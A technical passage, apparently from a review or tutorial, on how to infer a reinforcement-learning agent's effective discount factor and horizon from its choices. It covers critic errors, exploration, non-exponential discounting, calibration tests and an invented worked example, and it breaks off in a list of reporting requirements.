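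In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy recorded behaviour. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies methods that train the agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as an expert. In these methods, γ determines how much later departures from the expert's behaviour count compared with early ones, and does not weigh the task's rewards. An agent that copied the expert perfectly would have the expert's effective discount factor, whatever γ it was trained with.

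The choice of γ matters when the copying is imperfect, as it usually is. Ahn and colleagues derive an error bound in which a training discount below the one used for evaluation adds error from the mismatch but reduces the harm from mistakes about how the environment works. For realistic discount factors, the bound is far larger than any possible error, so it supports only the existence of a trade-off. In their experiments, existing methods became much worse as γ fell because they compared the agent's discounted visits with undiscounted recordings of the expert. This flaw resembles the missing γᵗ in policy gradients, and a poor imitation that results from it is weak evidence about the agent's patience.

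### Discount factors that change during training

Some training runs start with a low discount factor, which makes early learning easier, and raise it later. For example, OpenAI raised the discount factor of its Dota agent from 0.998 to 0.9997. If the agent adapts fully, its effective discount factor should match the final value, but the policy may keep behavior it learned earlier in training.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives conditions under which the schedule works. Nota shows that the usual update without γᵗ equals the gradient of the undiscounted return plus an error of at most a constant times 1 − γ. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast, the error approaches zero and training approaches a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero. A run with a constant learning rate, or one that stops raising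 γ at 0.9997, does not meet these conditions. The error bound also grows with episode length, so a γ of 0.99 may be close enough to 1 for episodes of ten steps but not for episodes of 1,000.

Habits persist because an agent learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. Suppose an agent trained with a low γ waits in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, and the designer then raises γ so that waiting becomes better. In the simplest policy-gradient model, with one parameter and exact updates, the agent needs about 76 times as many updates to reach a 50 per cent chance of waiting as it would if it started at 10 per cent. If training ends before then, the agent still takes the immediate reward, and its apparent horizon is too short for the final γ. If copies of the agent saved during training show that the longest delay it accepts was still rising at the end, the agent had not finished adapting to the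 new γ.

A listed discount factor may also describe only one part of the agent. Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns ten sets of action values, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network that mixes them differently in each state. The mixing network trains with γ = 1, but in the foraging task it still gave most of the weight to values with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.97, or horizons of 2 to 32 steps. Because the mix changes with the state, no single number in the training code describes how this agent discounts. The fitted γ should also vary with the state, and a single estimate would average over these differences.

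### Rewards the agent never found

An agent can't learn to wait for a reward it has never received. In the running example, suppose the agent can give up and take the reward of 1 at any of the ten steps, and it starts training by choosing at random between giving up and continuing. It then reaches the reward of 2 once in 1,024 episodes on average. The chance that it has never received the larger reward after 1,000 episodes is 38 per cent. With a delay of 20 steps, the chance is 99.9 per cent.

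An agent that never found the larger, later reward during training takes the immediate one at any training discount, so it looks short-sighted to an analyst whose model includes the later reward. Training records give the clearest evidence, because they show whether the agent ever received that reward. Without them, the analyst can start the agent one step before the larger reward. A short-sighted agent that knows about the reward will continue if its γ is above 0.5, because the discounted reward, 2γ, is then greater than the immediate reward of 1. An agent that never found the larger reward has no reason to continue.

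Another test is to train a new agent with the same γ but start some episodes near the reward. If the new agent waits when it starts from the beginning, the first agent's refusal to wait came from poor exploration. Poor exploration can also leave an agent unaware of a distant penalty. The agent may then walk towards the penalty because it has never experienced it, although this looks like indifference to the future.

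### Language models and undiscounted episodes

Reinforcement learning of language models often counts each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. At γ = 0.999, a score at the end of a 10,000-token answer has a weight of only 0.000045 at the first token. Setting γ to 1 gives the score full weight at every token. A method that scores only the finished answer and gives every token equal credit is also undiscounted, even if its code contains no discount factor.

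If a step is a whole conversation turn instead of a token, and each turn has 500 tokens, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 turns, or 50,000 tokens.

An agent's horizon can still be limited when its training discount is 1. Although 1/(1 − γ) becomes infinite, the return includes rewards only until the episode ends. Exponential discounting can't match this pattern at any γ, because all rewards within the episode count equally and later ones don't count at all. The analyst also has to find out what the training code treats as one episode, which might be a single answer, a conversation or a long task with hundreds of tool calls.

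Within an episode, a length limit can make an undiscounted agent look as if it discounts future reward. If the software cuts off long answers and scores them as failures, a longer attempt is riskier, and the agent may learn to finish early.

An agent trained on undiscounted episodes may also care about what happens after an episode ends. Training doesn't rule this out, because such an agent can earn the same return as one that ignores later events. A language model may also have picked up tendencies from pretraining. To learn whether an agent's horizon extends beyond the episode, an analyst needs to observe choices in which a gain before the end conflicts with a consequence after it.

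## How errors in the value function distort the estimate

Many agents choose actions by comparing values that a critic has learned. If the critic's estimates of distant rewards are wrong, the discount factor inferred from the agent's choices differs from the one used in training. The inferred factor may describe the agent's behaviour correctly, but we cannot tell from it whether the agent would act differently with a more accurate critic.

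### A small loss at every backup

A critic usually learns a state's value from the reward plus its own estimate for the next state, an update called a backup. Suppose that every backup loses a fraction κ of the next state's value. The learned values then settle at

V(s) = r + γ(1 − κ)E[V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation for an agent with an accurate critic and a discount factor of γ(1 − κ). The two agents have the same values, so they make the same choices. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, γ(1 − κ) is 0.9801. In the running example of 1 now or 2 later, the longest delay the agent will accept falls from about 69 steps to about 34. An observer cannot tell from the agent's choices in that environment whether the cause is a 1 per cent loss or a lower training discount.

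Such a loss can come from the kind of penalty that Amit and colleagues proved equivalent to a lower discount factor. For a common learning rule, adding about 0.005 times the squared value to half the squared one-step error lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9801. It also shrinks every reward by 1 per cent, but this doesn't affect which action is best. When the critic is a table and the data cover all states evenly, ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, has the same effect. Designers often apply weight decay to the critics of simulated robots, but for a neural network the match is only approximate, so its effect on the horizon has to be measured.

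The same loss makes an agent look indifferent to distant penalties. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic whose values shrink towards zero in a task where every reward is negative. A distant penalty then looks smaller than it is, as a distant gain would.

The equivalence is exact only if κ is the same in every state. If a critic loses 1 per cent per step in familiar states and 3 per cent in others, the agent's apparent discount factor is 0.98 in the familiar states and 0.96 in the others, so no single γ describes both.

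### Errors that hide distant rewards

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds less than 0.05 to an action's value once it is more than about 298 steps away. If the critic's values are typically wrong by 0.05, the agent can't reliably detect such a reward beyond that distance.

Small one-step errors can add up to a large error in a state's value. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues show that, along a fixed path in an undiscounted task, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. With 1,000 steps left and independent one-step errors of about 0.01, the total is typically about 0.3. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is about 10. Discounting gives later errors less weight, so the total levels off after roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Even so, at γ = 0.99, independent one-step errors of 0.007 typically produce a total error of about 0.05.

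The training loss measures only the one-step errors, so a low loss is weak evidence that long-range values are accurate. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this in a task called the combination lock, where the true values are known exactly. Its states form a line, and in each state the correct action moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of Q-learning with neural networks, one that backs up values over a single step and one over 64 steps. The one-step errors were similar, but the single-step version's values were much further from the truth, and its error was larger for states farther from the end of the line.

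In a modified version of the task, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues found that the error of single-step learning grew about a thousandfold when they lengthened the line from 512 to 4,096 states. The true values grew only eightfold, so the error increased relative to the values.

Other results suggest less distortion. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) trained critics to predict the number of steps between two states of a combination lock. With 2,048 states and 64-step backups, the average error for pairs at least 1,024 steps apart was 9.1 steps, or less than 1 per cent of the distance. An error of that size would barely change an estimated horizon. All these experiments measured values or distances in undiscounted tasks, and none fitted a discount factor to the agents' choices.

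An invented example shows how additive error affects such a fit. An agent with γ = 0.99 always takes the action with the higher learned value. In many different states, it chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, both d steps away. Each learned value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Delay | True difference in value | States in which the agent chooses the 2 |
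|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.366 | nearly 100% |
| 200 steps | 0.134 | 97% |
| 300 steps | 0.049 | 76% |
| 400 steps | 0.018 | 60% |

At 400 steps the agent looks almost indifferent. If the errors were equally large at every delay, a soft-optimal model with a single temperature λ would describe these choices fairly well. But errors accumulate, so they are usually smaller for nearby rewards. Suppose the agent's choices between nearby rewards fit λ = 0.01. To explain the 97 per cent at 200 steps with the same λ, the analyst would have to set γ to 0.983, which gives a horizon of 60 steps instead of 100.

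Varying the size of the later reward avoids this mistake. At a delay of 200 steps, a reward of about 7.5 is worth the same as 1 now, so the agent should choose the later reward in half the states, however large the errors are, provided they favour each option equally often. Repeating the choice in a single state also helps. A critic with fixed weights makes the same error every time, so the agent in the table will repeat its choice, while an agent that samples its actions at a high temperature will vary it.

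### Overestimation that looks like patience

Some errors make an agent look too patient. Q-learning backs up the highest estimated value in the next state, and when several actions are about equally good, that estimate is probably too high. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) explains that any kind of estimation error can therefore bias the values upwards, and that repeated backups can enlarge the bias. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones when zero-mean random noise was added to the values used in each backup.

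Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can take a reward of 1 now or receive 2 after 100 steps. Waiting is worth 0.73, so the agent should take the 1. Suppose also that it chooses among four equivalent moves that earn nothing at each of the 99 steps in between, and that each learned value has an independent error with a standard deviation of only 0.005. The highest of four such errors averages 0.0051. Discounted and summed over the wait, these errors add 0.32, which raises the learned value of waiting to about 1.05. The agent therefore waits, and an analyst who knows the rewards would infer a γ above 0.993 and a horizon of at least 145 steps.

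An agent's apparent patience depends on the number of actions available as well as the delay. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) supports this claim, although it studies learning in general and does not measure apparent patience. It finds that overestimation becomes severe when there are many actions, and that when some states offer more actions than others, an agent can be drawn towards actions with larger overestimates.

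Jeon and Lee isolated the effect of choosing among noisy estimates. Some of their critics estimated a long distance by combining two shorter ones through an intermediate state. In the combination lock, every intermediate state on the path gives the same true total, so a method that favours the state with the best estimate is favouring estimation errors. Replacing this optimistic rule with a neutral one reduced the long-range error.

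Many algorithms try to correct overestimation by training several critics. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), averaging a finite number of critics reduces the bias but never removes it. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports that taking the lowest of their estimates can produce either overestimation or underestimation, depending on the number of critics and the environment. Of two agents trained with the same discount factor, one could therefore look more patient than the other because it used a different number of critics.

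### Comparing predictions with realised returns

An analyst with access to the critic can test its predictions directly:

1. Place the agent at several known delays from a reward.
2. Record the critic's value at each delay.
3. Let the agent continue, and discount the rewards it actually receives at the training discount.
4. Average over many runs and compare the two figures at each delay.

The next table shows what to expect for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99. The middle column is for a loss of 1 per cent per backup, and the last is for a critic whose values are all 0.05 too high.

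| Delay | Realised discounted return | Prediction with proportional loss | Prediction with constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.954 |
| 50 steps | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.655 |
| 100 steps | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.416 |
| 200 steps | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.184 |

With proportional loss, the ratio of prediction to return falls by 1 per cent for every extra step, so the logarithm of the prediction plotted against delay is a straight line that is too steep. With a constant error, the line flattens at long delays. Overestimation from noisy maxima grows with the number of options along the way. In the example with four moves, the critic would predict 1.05 for waiting, but the realised return would be 0.73.

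When the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the critic's predicted value V can also be converted to the number of steps to the goal. Jeon and Lee calculate this distance as log V/log γ. If γ is 0.99 and the critic loses 1 per cent of the value at each backup, the formula gives a distance of 100 steps for a goal that is 50 steps away.

The comparison requires returns from the policy that the critic evaluates. If the agent avoids waiting, the analyst has to force it to start waiting and then let it act normally. If the critic's values include an entropy bonus, the returns must include it too. If a separate network chooses the actions, the analyst should check that those actions follow the critic's ranking, because otherwise the critic's errors don't explain the behaviour.

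### Retraining the agent

An analyst without access to the critic may still be able to retrain the agent with the same γ, either for longer or with a larger network. If the estimated horizon changes, errors in the original agent's value function are a likely cause, although incomplete exploration or slow policy learning could also explain it.

A horizon that stays the same is weaker evidence. In the combination lock, Park and colleagues found that larger networks and lower learning rates reduced the value error little or not at all. Longer training can even increase the error. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compares a critic's predictions with true values at the start of episodes. In one version of the agent, the critic's overestimation grew almost linearly over two million training steps without levelling off.

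Lengthening the backup is a better test because errors can enter the values fewer times while the discount per step stays the same. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that when each backup spans h steps, accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, this factor falls from 100 to about 10.

If the 1 per cent loss in the running example occurs once every ten steps instead of at every step, the delay at which the agent stops waiting rises from about 34 steps to about 63. An agent with an accurate critic and a training discount of 0.9801 would still stop at about 34, so this experiment distinguishes two agents that choice data could not tell apart when the loss occurred at every step.

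Longer backups also introduce bias if the training data include poor actions, because later mistakes then lower the learned value of earlier actions. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues inserted random wrong actions into recordings of the combination lock. Their 64-step method failed even when 88 per cent of the recorded segments contained no mistake. In a waiting task, recordings in which the agent gives up halfway would make waiting look less valuable and the retrained agent less patient. The test is therefore most reliable with data from near-optimal behaviour.

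### Testing in environments with few states

In an environment with few states, a table can store every value separately, so if training converges, the critic's errors disappear and the agent's choices reflect the training discount. In a suitable example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other is worth 200γ⁴, so the second is better when γ is above 0.473. (The paper gives the threshold as 0.5, but by the values in its own table, the second branch is already better there.) If a network trained with γ = 0.5 chooses the immediate 10, something other than the training discount is affecting its choice.

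Such a short task can miss errors that matter over long delays. A loss of 1 per cent per step lowers the value of the second branch only from 12.5 to 12.0, so the agent still makes the right choice. Only a loss above 5 per cent per step would change that choice. A corridor of 100 cells is more informative because it is long enough for a small loss to accumulate but small enough for a table. The analyst can train a tabular agent and a network agent in the corridor with the same γ and compare the longest delay each accepts.

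Agreement in the corridor does not guarantee accuracy in a larger environment. Jeon and Lee compared two training schedules for the same method, an unordered one and an ordered one that learned short distances before the longer ones that depend on them. With 1,024 states, the average long-range errors were similar, at 1.8 steps for the ordered schedule and 1.6 for the unordered one. With 2,048 states, the unordered schedule's error rose to 9.1 steps, while the ordered schedule's hardly changed.

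### Whether prediction requires the distinction

Someone who only wants to predict a fixed agent in a familiar environment may not need to know why it discounts as it does. If the agent was trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and every backup lost 1 per cent of the value, a discount factor of 0.9801 would predict its choices exactly, and 0.99 would predict them less accurately.

The cause matters because further training may remove the loss and double the delay the agent accepts, whereas it would not change an agent trained accurately with a discount factor of 0.9801.

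Changing the rewards can also show that an explanation is wrong. The agent whose additive errors led the analyst to estimate γ at 0.983 has an actual γ of 0.99. If it is offered 1 now or 100 after 400 steps, it should wait, because the later reward is worth 1.8 at its actual γ. At the estimated γ, that reward is worth only 0.12, so the analyst would predict that the agent takes the immediate reward. This test assumes that the critic has learned about the larger reward and that its errors have not grown with it.

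Overestimation causes the reverse mistake when the agent has fewer moves to choose from. An analyst who saw the agent wait 100 steps with four moves available at each step would expect it to wait just as long with only one. But with one move, the agent no longer selects the highest of several errors at each step, so the learned value of waiting falls back to about 0.73 and the agent takes the reward of 1.

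## Testing an estimate

Fitting γ to an agent's choices always produces a best-fitting value, even if the agent doesn't discount exponentially. An estimate therefore has to pass two kinds of test. One checks whether a single discount factor can describe the agent, and the other checks whether the estimator would have found the right value.

### Delaying both rewards

In the running example, three agents choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after d steps. All three wait when d is at most 50 and take the immediate reward when d is larger. The first discounts exponentially with γ = 0.986. The second discounts hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + 0.02t) on a reward t steps away. The third doesn't discount, but it ignores every reward more than 50 steps ahead. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting would estimate a horizon of 73 steps for all three.

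The analyst can tell them apart by delaying both rewards by 30 steps, so that the agent chooses between a reward of 1 after 30 steps and a reward of 2 after 30 + d steps.

| Agent | Longest d accepted at first | Longest d accepted with 30 steps added | Horizon an exponential fit would then give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50 | 50 | 73 steps |
| Hyperbolic | 50 | 80 | 116 steps |
| Truncated | 50 | 20 | 29 steps |

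The added delay multiplies both of the exponential agent's values by γ³⁰, so their order doesn't change. The hyperbolic agent is indifferent when 2/(1 + 0.02(30 + d)) = 1/(1 + 0.02 × 30), which gives d = 80. The truncated agent counts the later reward only if 30 + d is at most 50. Each extra step of common delay therefore raises the hyperbolic agent's limit on d by one step and lowers the truncated agent's by one.

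Economists call the property behind this test stationarity. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Koopmans showed in 1960 that an agent discounts exponentially if its preferences depend on relative delays instead of calendar dates and it prefers a reward sooner to the same reward later. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes the same property using weights. Under exponential discounting, if two rewards are k steps apart, the weight of the later one relative to the earlier one is γᵏ, however far away they are.

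The analyst doesn't need to know the reward to use this test. If the added steps give the same reward whichever option the agent chose, they add equal amounts to both values and multiply the difference between them by γ³⁰. A wrong assumption about the size of the rewards therefore can't make an exponential agent fail. For the same reason, passing the test is no evidence that the estimated γ is correct.

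The agent must choose before the common delay begins and be unable to change its choice later. It must also be able to observe the common delay and have trained on a range of such delays. If its choices are noisy, the analyst should compare the delays at which it waits half the time, because a smaller difference in value makes every choice more random. With a temperature of 0.2, d = 50 and 30 steps added, soft-optimal versions of the three agents would wait in 50, 67 and 0.7 per cent of trials. A hundred trials would usually be enough to distinguish them.

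### What a failed test can mean

An agent that fails the test may have no unusual time preference. Fedus and colleagues describe how hyperbolic discounting can arise from uncertainty about risk. Suppose that each episode has a constant termination risk that the agent can't observe, and that these risks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k per step. The chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1 + kt). If k = 0.02, Schultheis and colleagues' formula gives an expected risk of 2 per cent per step at the start of an episode and 1.25 per cent after the agent has survived 30 steps. The expected risk falls because survival is evidence that the episode's risk is low. An undiscounted agent trained on such episodes could look just like the hyperbolic agent in the table. Showing the agent each episode's risk during training should remove the effect.

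Averaging over several discount factors has a similar result. Fedus and colleagues built their hyperbolic agent by combining action values learned with many discount factors. As the delay to a reward grows, the contributions from low discount factors shrink fastest, so the combination discounts distant rewards less steeply than near ones. An ordinary agent whose decisions mix several internal discount factors should therefore fail the test in the same direction.

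A deadline can look like truncation. If every episode ends at step 50, even an undiscounted agent accepts a delay of up to 50 steps at the start, but only 20 if both options are first postponed by 30. The analyst can tell the two apart by offering the original choice 20 steps into an episode. An agent with a moving 50-step window still accepts a delay of 50, while an agent facing the deadline accepts only 30. This matters for prediction because the agent with the deadline can keep to its original plan, whereas the one with the moving window may change its plan as new rewards enter the window. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows the discount function to change with the agent's age and characterises which functions keep its plans consistent.

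If none of these explanations applies, the analyst can fit a different discount function. Schultheis and colleagues derive a method for estimating the parameters of such a function from decisions in continuous time and demonstrate it on two simulated problems.

### Planning when preferences change

A hyperbolic agent's preferences can reverse as a reward approaches, so a model of the agent must also specify how the agent handles the reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three ways of planning. A resolute agent follows the plan that was best at the start of the episode. A naïve agent makes a new best plan in every state, without anticipating that it may abandon the plan later. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given those choices.

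In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16 and receive 30 one step later. At either decision, it can instead go home for a reward of 0. If rewards t steps away are weighted by 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would prefer to go home.

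The last column below, calculated for this explanation, gives the values of γ for which both of the agent's choices would be optimal under exponential discounting.

| Agent | First decision | Decision after buying | Values of γ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buy | Exercise | Above 0.590 |
| Naïve | Buy | Go home | None |
| Sophisticated | Go home | Go home | Below 0.533 |

All three agents have the same reward and the same discount function, yet someone who fitted an exponential discount function to their trajectories would conclude that one is patient, another impatient and the third irrational. Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions coincide with ordinary optimality when discounting is exponential, so the distinction didn't arise earlier.

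A resolute agent can also appear noisy. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later. At the start of the episode, it values these rewards at 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. Two steps into the episode, a resolute agent still discounts from the start, so it values them at 0.67 and 0.75 and waits for the 3. An analyst who recorded the state but not the time would see inconsistent choices and might raise the temperature to explain them.

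### Inferring a reward from a non-exponential agent

Skalse and Abate's main results assume that the analyst knows the discount function and wants to infer the reward. They also assume that each kind of agent samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). For naïve and sophisticated agents, they prove that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when their action values differ only by a function of the state. The same condition holds for an exponential agent. However, no simple formula gives the alternative rewards, so the analyst has to compute them by working backwards from the end of the episode.

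A reward inferred under one discount function may not predict the behaviour of an agent with a different one. If the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then for every true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour under the first function and different behaviour under the second. This holds in almost any environment with a bounded episode length, because the environment only has to contain a state that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action. If the one-step weights agree but the weights at some later step differ, the same problem occurs in at least one environment.

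The hyperbolic agent in the running example gives a reward one step away a weight of 1/1.02, or 0.980, but the γ that fits its 50-step limit is 0.986, so the theorem applies. An analyst who inferred this agent's reward using unlimited data and the correct hyperbolic model, then solved for the best policy at γ = 0.986, could still get the wrong policy.

These existence results don't measure how large the error would be, and restrictions on the reward can exclude the misleading alternatives. The proofs assume episodes of bounded length, since hyperbolic weights sum to infinity in a task that never ends. Skalse and Abate also leave open what happens when the analyst uses the wrong discount function to infer the reward, which is the more common mistake.

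### Foresight that varies with the state

An agent may also look further ahead in some states than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this in people playing two simulated road games. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway.

Their method extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a classifier to tell a person's actions from a model's and learns a reward from the classifier. The method's first stage learns one reward and four policies, each of which explicitly adds up that reward over a different number of steps, called its depth. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for drivers. Each policy has its own critic to estimate the value of everything after those steps. The second stage freezes the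 policies and trains a network, called a router, that gives each depth a probability in every state. The model's action probabilities are the average of the four policies' probabilities, weighted by the router's probabilities.

Kim and colleagues prove that changing γ cannot reproduce this truncation, because the weights on explicitly summed rewards fall to zero after h steps, whereas geometric weights never reach zero. The proof does not show that the agents behave differently. The exponential and truncated agents above weighted rewards differently but made the same choices until the analyst delayed both rewards.

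The critics weaken the distinction further. Kim and colleagues note that if each critic were exact, the expected advantage of an action would be the same at every depth. In their model, depth determines how much a policy relies on observed rewards instead of its critic's estimates, and does not strictly limit how far ahead a person can see.

The next table gives the share of participants' actions that each model predicted correctly in episodes held out from training.

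| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The best evidence for state-dependent foresight is the improvement from the third row to the fourth, because those two models differ only in how they mix the same policies. The improvement over standard AIRL is larger but harder to interpret, since the new method also drops a shaping term. Direct imitation predicted best, which shows that high accuracy doesn't require a correct account of how people plan.

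On average, the inferred depth was lower near vehicles for pedestrians and higher near them for drivers. Kim and colleagues tested measures of this variation by simulating participants from the fitted models and refitting the router. Refitting recovered the ranking of participants by how much their depth changed near a vehicle well, with correlations of 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.77 for drivers. A second measure, of how much depth varied across states in general, was less reliable. It should have been zero for simulated pedestrians whose depth did not depend on the state, but its median was 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original fitted models.

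This weakens one of the paper's psychological findings, that depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians. The correlation was −0.295, but it shrank to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. The simulations produced a similar correlation without any state-dependence. More impulsive drivers showed a larger change in depth near vehicles, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, drivers' rankings on this measure agreed only weakly between training runs. Kim and colleagues also point out that noisier choices near vehicles could be mistaken for a change in depth.

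### Calibration with known discount factors

Simulations like these can also test an estimate of γ. The analyst trains agents with several known discount factors in the same environment, runs the estimator on each agent's choices, and compares the estimates with the known values. The estimates should be in the right order and close to those values. Yao and colleagues' algorithms met only the first requirement, ordering agents correctly but overestimating most of their discount factors.

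An error in level may arise because the estimator is wrong or because the agent's effective discount factor differs from its training discount. A test on trained agents cannot separate these causes. The analyst can test the estimator alone by computing the exact values for each known γ and simulating an agent that chooses actions based on those values, with realistic noise. The simulated agent's effective discount factor is γ by construction, so any systematic error must come from the estimator.

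In the invented example below, the estimates for the trained agents are in the right order but too low. The environment may have a 1 per cent termination risk per step that the estimator does not account for, or the estimator could be correct and each agent's critic may lose 1 per cent of the value at every backup. In both cases the estimator returns 0.99γ.

| Known γ | True horizon | Estimate for trained agents | Exactly solved agents, overlooked risk | Exactly solved agents, lossy critic |
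|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 17 steps | 17 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 34 steps | 34 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |

If the estimates for exactly solved agents are also too low, the analyst should correct the estimator. If they are accurate, the trained agents have shorter horizons than their training discounts imply, and the analyst should keep the estimates for the trained agents.

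The environment must give agents with different discount factors a reason to behave differently. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tested two kinds of planning agent, one that values information as well as reward and one that plans for reward alone, in three tasks at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. In the simplest task, both succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ, so their success rates could not be used for calibration. In the other two tasks, the information-seeking agent had no advantage at 0.9 or 0.95. At 0.99 its success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other, with similar gaps at γ = 1. The size of that advantage could distinguish 0.95 from 0.99 but not 0.9 from 0.95.

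Calibration should also cover several noise levels. In the simulations of *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), estimates of a learning rate above 0.5 depended mostly on how noisy the choices were and hardly at all on the true rate. Noise could distort an estimate of γ in the same way. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) reports that parameter recovery could be poor even when the fitted model had the right form and the noise was known.

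Each simulated dataset should have as many choices as the real one. The analyst can then check whether about 95 of every 100 nominal 95 per cent intervals contain the true γ. It also helps to include an agent whose choices carry no information about γ, such as one that follows the rule "always wait". A narrow interval for that agent would show that the estimator's precision does not come from the data.

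Calibration cannot show whether the assumed reward is correct, because the simulated agents receive that same reward. If the real agent trained with an extra shaping reward, the estimator could pass every calibration test and still give the wrong discount factor.

### Predicting choices in new environments

To test an estimate, the analyst fixes it, predicts the agent's choices in an environment not used in the fit, and compares the predictions with what the agent does. This tests the reward, the discount function and the choice model together. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues used estimates this way to predict an agent's next policy after each change of environment.

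The competing explanations should predict different behavior in the new environment. If the later reward in the running example is 4 instead of 2, the exponential agent accepts delays of up to 100 steps, the hyperbolic agent up to 150, and the truncated agent still 50.

The analyst should compare the estimate's predictions with those of simpler models, including one that uses the training discount and one that repeats the agent's average behaviour. The test environment should also stay within the range the agent trained on.

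### A worked estimate

The agent in this example and all its data are invented. A network trained with a discount of 0.99 makes its only choice at the start of each episode, between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after d steps. It can observe the delays and the rewards. In training, it saw delays of up to 200 steps, common delays (added to both options) of up to 60 steps, and later rewards of up to 5. The software samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), and the analyst does not know λ. The reward code contains no shaping terms, and episodes never end early.

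The analyst records 100 independent choices at each of three delays (20, 40 and 60 steps) and fits γ and λ by maximum likelihood. The best fit is λ = 0.20 and γ = 0.980, which gives a horizon of 50 steps, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 46 to 55 steps. The analyst also fits a hyperbolic model, then uses both models to predict 100 choices in each of two new situations.

| Situation | Observed waits in 100 | Exponential model | Hyperbolic model |
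|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (fitted) | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| 40 steps (fitted) | 37 | 37 | 36 |
| 60 steps (fitted) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 50 steps, both rewards 30 steps later (predicted) | 31 | 33 | 60 |
| 60 steps, later reward of 4 (predicted) | 70 | 72 | 95 |

On the first three rows, the log-likelihoods of the two models differ by only about 0.1, too little to show which kind of discounting the agent uses. The exponential model fits clearly better on the added-delay test in the fourth row and the larger-reward test in the fifth. A model with the same λ but a γ equal to the training discount would predict that the agent waits almost every time in the fifth row.

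In the first three rows, the waiting rate falls gradually from 84 to 37 to 12, which rules out two other models. An ε-greedy agent would have just two waiting rates, a high one on one side of its indifference point and a low one on the other. So would a soft-optimal agent that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps.

The estimate depends partly on the soft-optimal model of choice. If the analyst assumes only that the agent picks the better option more than half the time, the agent's 84 waits at a 20-step delay imply a γ above 0.966, and its 37 waits at a 40-step delay imply a γ below 0.983. Even unlimited data at these delays would only place the horizon between 29 and 58 steps, whereas under the soft-optimal model they would determine a single value.

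To calibrate the estimator, the analyst simulates exactly solved agents with λ = 0.2, the same three delays and 100 choices at each delay. About 95 per cent of the estimates fall between 17 and 25 steps when the true horizon is 20, between 46 and 55 when it is 50, and between 88 and 116 when it is 100. The estimator therefore recovers both the order of the horizons and their approximate lengths. Newly trained networks with the same three discount factors give estimates of about 17, 34 and 50 steps, so the gap between estimated and true horizons arises in training.

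The gap comes from the critic, whose predictions are too low for distant rewards. After retraining with ten-step backups, the agent accepts longer delays. The analyst can conclude that this agent behaves as if its horizon were about 50 steps, half the 100 implied by its training discount, and that better value learning would probably lengthen that horizon.

### What to report

A reader can judge an estimated discount factor only if the report includes:

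- The reward assumed and where it came from, such as the training code or a guess about the task. Step costs, shaping terms and termination risks belong here. So does any assumption that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct, a condition that Rawat and Rust note in Abbring and Daljord's results on identifying the discount factor.
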